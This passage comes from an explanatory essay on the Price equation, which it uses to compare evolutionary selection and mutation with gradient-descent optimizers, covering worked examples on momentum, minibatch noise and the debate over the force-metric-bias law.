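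The crowding example violates the first two assumptions. Its transmission term is −0.067, just as in the mutation example, although nothing has mutated. If we track the frequency of A instead of fitness, the transmission term is still −0.067 with mutation, but it is zero with crowding because all of A's offspring are As.

The second assumption also fails for some common definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives, and fitness that depends on opponents' strategies or on the makeup of a group. It can hold for survival or the number of offspring if individuals don't affect one another.

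Iacovacci argues that the theorem remains nearly exact when fitness depends only weakly on the makeup of the population, with an error proportional to the square of the mutation rate. This argument covers only the changes in makeup caused by mutation, but selection changes the makeup too. In the crowding example the mutation rate is zero, so the error should also be zero, but the formula predicts a rise in average fitness of 0.167 when the actual rise is 0.1. The approximation therefore also requires that selection change the makeup slowly, or that fitness respond very little to those changes.

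The third assumption is reasonable for ordinary copying errors in DNA. Iacovacci cites Luria and Delbrück's experiments, which showed that mutations in bacteria arise before the conditions that make them useful. Some sites in DNA mutate 10 to 50 times as often as average, but comparing mutations at similar sites can account for this.

Stress is a more serious problem, because it can lower a bacterium's fitness and also raise its mutation rate by a factor of 10 to 100. Suppose half of the cells are stressed, with a fitness of 1 and a mutation rate of 10%, and the rest have a fitness of 2 and a mutation rate of 1%. Even if the mutations have no effect on fitness, mutants have an average fitness of 1.09 and non-mutants 1.52, because most of the mutants come from the stressed half. Comparing stressed cells only with other stressed cells removes the false effect.

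The theorem covers a single generation of a very large population that reproduces asexually. Chance has a larger effect in small populations, and recombination changes the genetic background on which a mutation acts. A gradient step would violate the third assumption, because the algorithm computes the step based on its expected effect. A natural experiment is unnecessary in that case, since a programmer can run the same network with and without the step.

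### Switching a process off

Under plain gradient training, moving weight decay into the loss makes the bias term zero without changing any parameter, so it only changes the accounting. Turning weight decay off does change the parameters, which suggests that the most direct check is to remove a process and compare the outcomes.

For one generation of the A/B example, the standard term correctly predicts that removing mutation raises A's next frequency by 0.067. But adding up the terms over many generations is misleading.

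| After ten generations | With mutation | Without mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of selection terms | +1.132 | +0.499 |
| Sum of transmission terms | −0.834 | 0 |
| Frequency of A | 0.799 | 0.999 |

The transmission terms add up to −0.834, but removing mutation raises A's final frequency by only 0.2. Mutation keeps producing Bs, so selection raises A's frequency by more in total than it would without mutation. Without mutation, A would soon make up almost the whole population, and selection could then raise its frequency only slightly.

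It is also an error to conclude that a process has no effect because it adds nothing to the transmission term. In the earlier comparison between selection and gradient descent, mutations added nothing to the term's total, but removing them slowed the population's progress.

There is sometimes more than one way to switch off a process. For example, an optimizer with a learning rate of 0.1, a momentum factor of 0.9 and a running average of gradients that starts at zero moves a parameter by −9.1 over 100 steps on a constant slope of −1. Deleting the contribution of past gradients leaves only a tenth of the current gradient in each step, so the parameter moves by −1. Setting the momentum factor to zero gives the current gradient its full weight, so the parameter moves by −10.

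Momentum therefore speeds up the movement ninefold in the first comparison and slows it slightly in the second. The first comparison removes exactly what is defined as bias in the force-metric-bias law, while the second is closer to a choice a programmer would face. A fair comparison of two optimizers would also tune the learning rate separately for each.

A programmer can remove minibatch noise by computing each gradient from all the training data, but comparing the average parameter with and without noise may not show the noise's effect. Suppose performance is −(θ² − 1)²/4, which has peaks at −1 and 1 and a low point between them at 0. Without noise, a run that starts at exactly 0 stays there because the slope is zero. With a little noise, it moves away and ends near one of the peaks. Over many runs, the average of θ is close to zero either way, but performance improves from −0.25 to nearly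 0 only with noise.

Switching off a process shows that it matters, but showing how it matters takes a second intervention on the suspected path. For example, Liu and colleagues removed weight decay but kept the relative size of the steps the same.

### What the force-metric-bias law can and can't explain

Grimmer calls the force-metric-bias law "taxonomic rather than generative". The law sorts an optimizer's parts into M, f, b and ξ. It doesn't specify what kind of reproduction, mortality or fitness landscape could make a population follow the same steps as the optimizer, or whether any could.

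Frank writes that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis" and describes it as a partition of change that is useful for the connections it reveals. This is a more modest claim than the law's name suggests. Grimmer's description is therefore accurate, but it contradicts Frank only if the law is meant to explain how evolution works.

As a partition, the law fits any step equally well, whether or not the step improves performance. Suppose the slope of performance is 6, M is 0.1, and a badly written program moves the parameter downhill by 0.6. Then Mf is +0.6, so the bias must be −1.2 for the two to add up to the step of −0.6.

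Frank also says that the law can help people design algorithms, which requires more than a partition. He therefore assumes that a good step maximizes the expected gain in performance minus a penalty for the distance moved. If the penalty is Δθ²/(2M), the best step is Mf. With the same slope and M, a step of 0.6 gains 3.6 and has a penalty of 1.8, for a net gain of 1.8, while steps of 0.5 and 0.7 each have a net gain of 1.75. This is a reason to prefer one step to another, but it comes from the assumed penalty, and the programmer still has to choose M.

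Grimmer's own model assumes asexual reproduction and blind, unbiased mutation, so it excludes ordinary momentum and learning rates that rise too quickly. A biologist could check whether those assumptions hold for a given species, but no observation could conflict with the law.

Grimmer shows that, in this model, a form of Newton's method and several other optimizers are faithful simulations of evolution once the right noise is added. But the modeller chooses the shape of the group to follow at every step, and Grimmer sees no reason to expect a population's variance to take that shape naturally. The result therefore shows that a population's history contains lineages that move as the optimizer does, but not that such lineages are common or that evolution uses Newton's method.
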